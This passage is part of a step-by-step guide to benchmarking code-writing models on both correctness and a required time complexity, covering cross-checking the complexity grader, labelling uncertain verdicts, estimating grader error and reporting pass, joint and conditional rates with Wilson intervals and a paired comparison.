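4. Check the complexity class by a second method. This matters most for a stated requirement, which stress tests alone can't confirm. Since stress tests and curve fitting both rely on timing, they may make the same mistakes, so the second method should include reading the code. If two methods were each wrong about 15% of programs, roughly the rate at which the grader built by Chambon and colleagues disagreed with a human reviewer, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 26% of programs. When they agreed, they would be wrong only 3% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would be higher.

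5. Label a program "uncertain" if the methods disagree or one of them can't reach a verdict. Suppose the grader accepts 36 of model A's 80 correct programs, rejects 36 and is uncertain about eight. A's joint rate is then between 36% and 44%. If the grader accepts 47 of B's 55, rejects four and is uncertain about four, B's joint rate is between 47% and 51%. B leads however the uncertain programs turn out. If the ranges overlapped, someone would have to inspect those programs before ranking the models.

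6. Estimate the grader's own errors by checking a random sample of its verdicts on each model by hand, and report both error rates so that readers can correct the results.

7. Report all three rates with intervals, along with the comparison on shared problems. If inspection finds that four of A's uncertain programs and three of B's meet the requirement, the totals are those of the original example. The 95% Wilson intervals are as follows:

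| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% (71–87%) | 55% (45–64%) |
| Joint rate | 40% (31–50%) | 50% (40–60%) |
| Conditional rate | 50% (39–61%) | 91% (80–96%) |

These intervals apply when a model writes one program per problem. If it writes several, programs for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the intervals should be based on variation between problems rather than on the assumption that every program is independent.

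Because both models worked on the same problems, the overlap between the intervals for the joint rate doesn't settle whether B's lead is due to chance. A better test uses only the problems on which exactly one model wrote a correct and efficient program. In case 1 above, both models could have succeeded on 35 problems, A alone on 5 and B alone on 15. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. In case 2, both could have succeeded on 20, A alone on 20 and B alone on 30, and that probability is about 20%. The totals are the same in both cases, so the grader should publish the verdicts for each problem.
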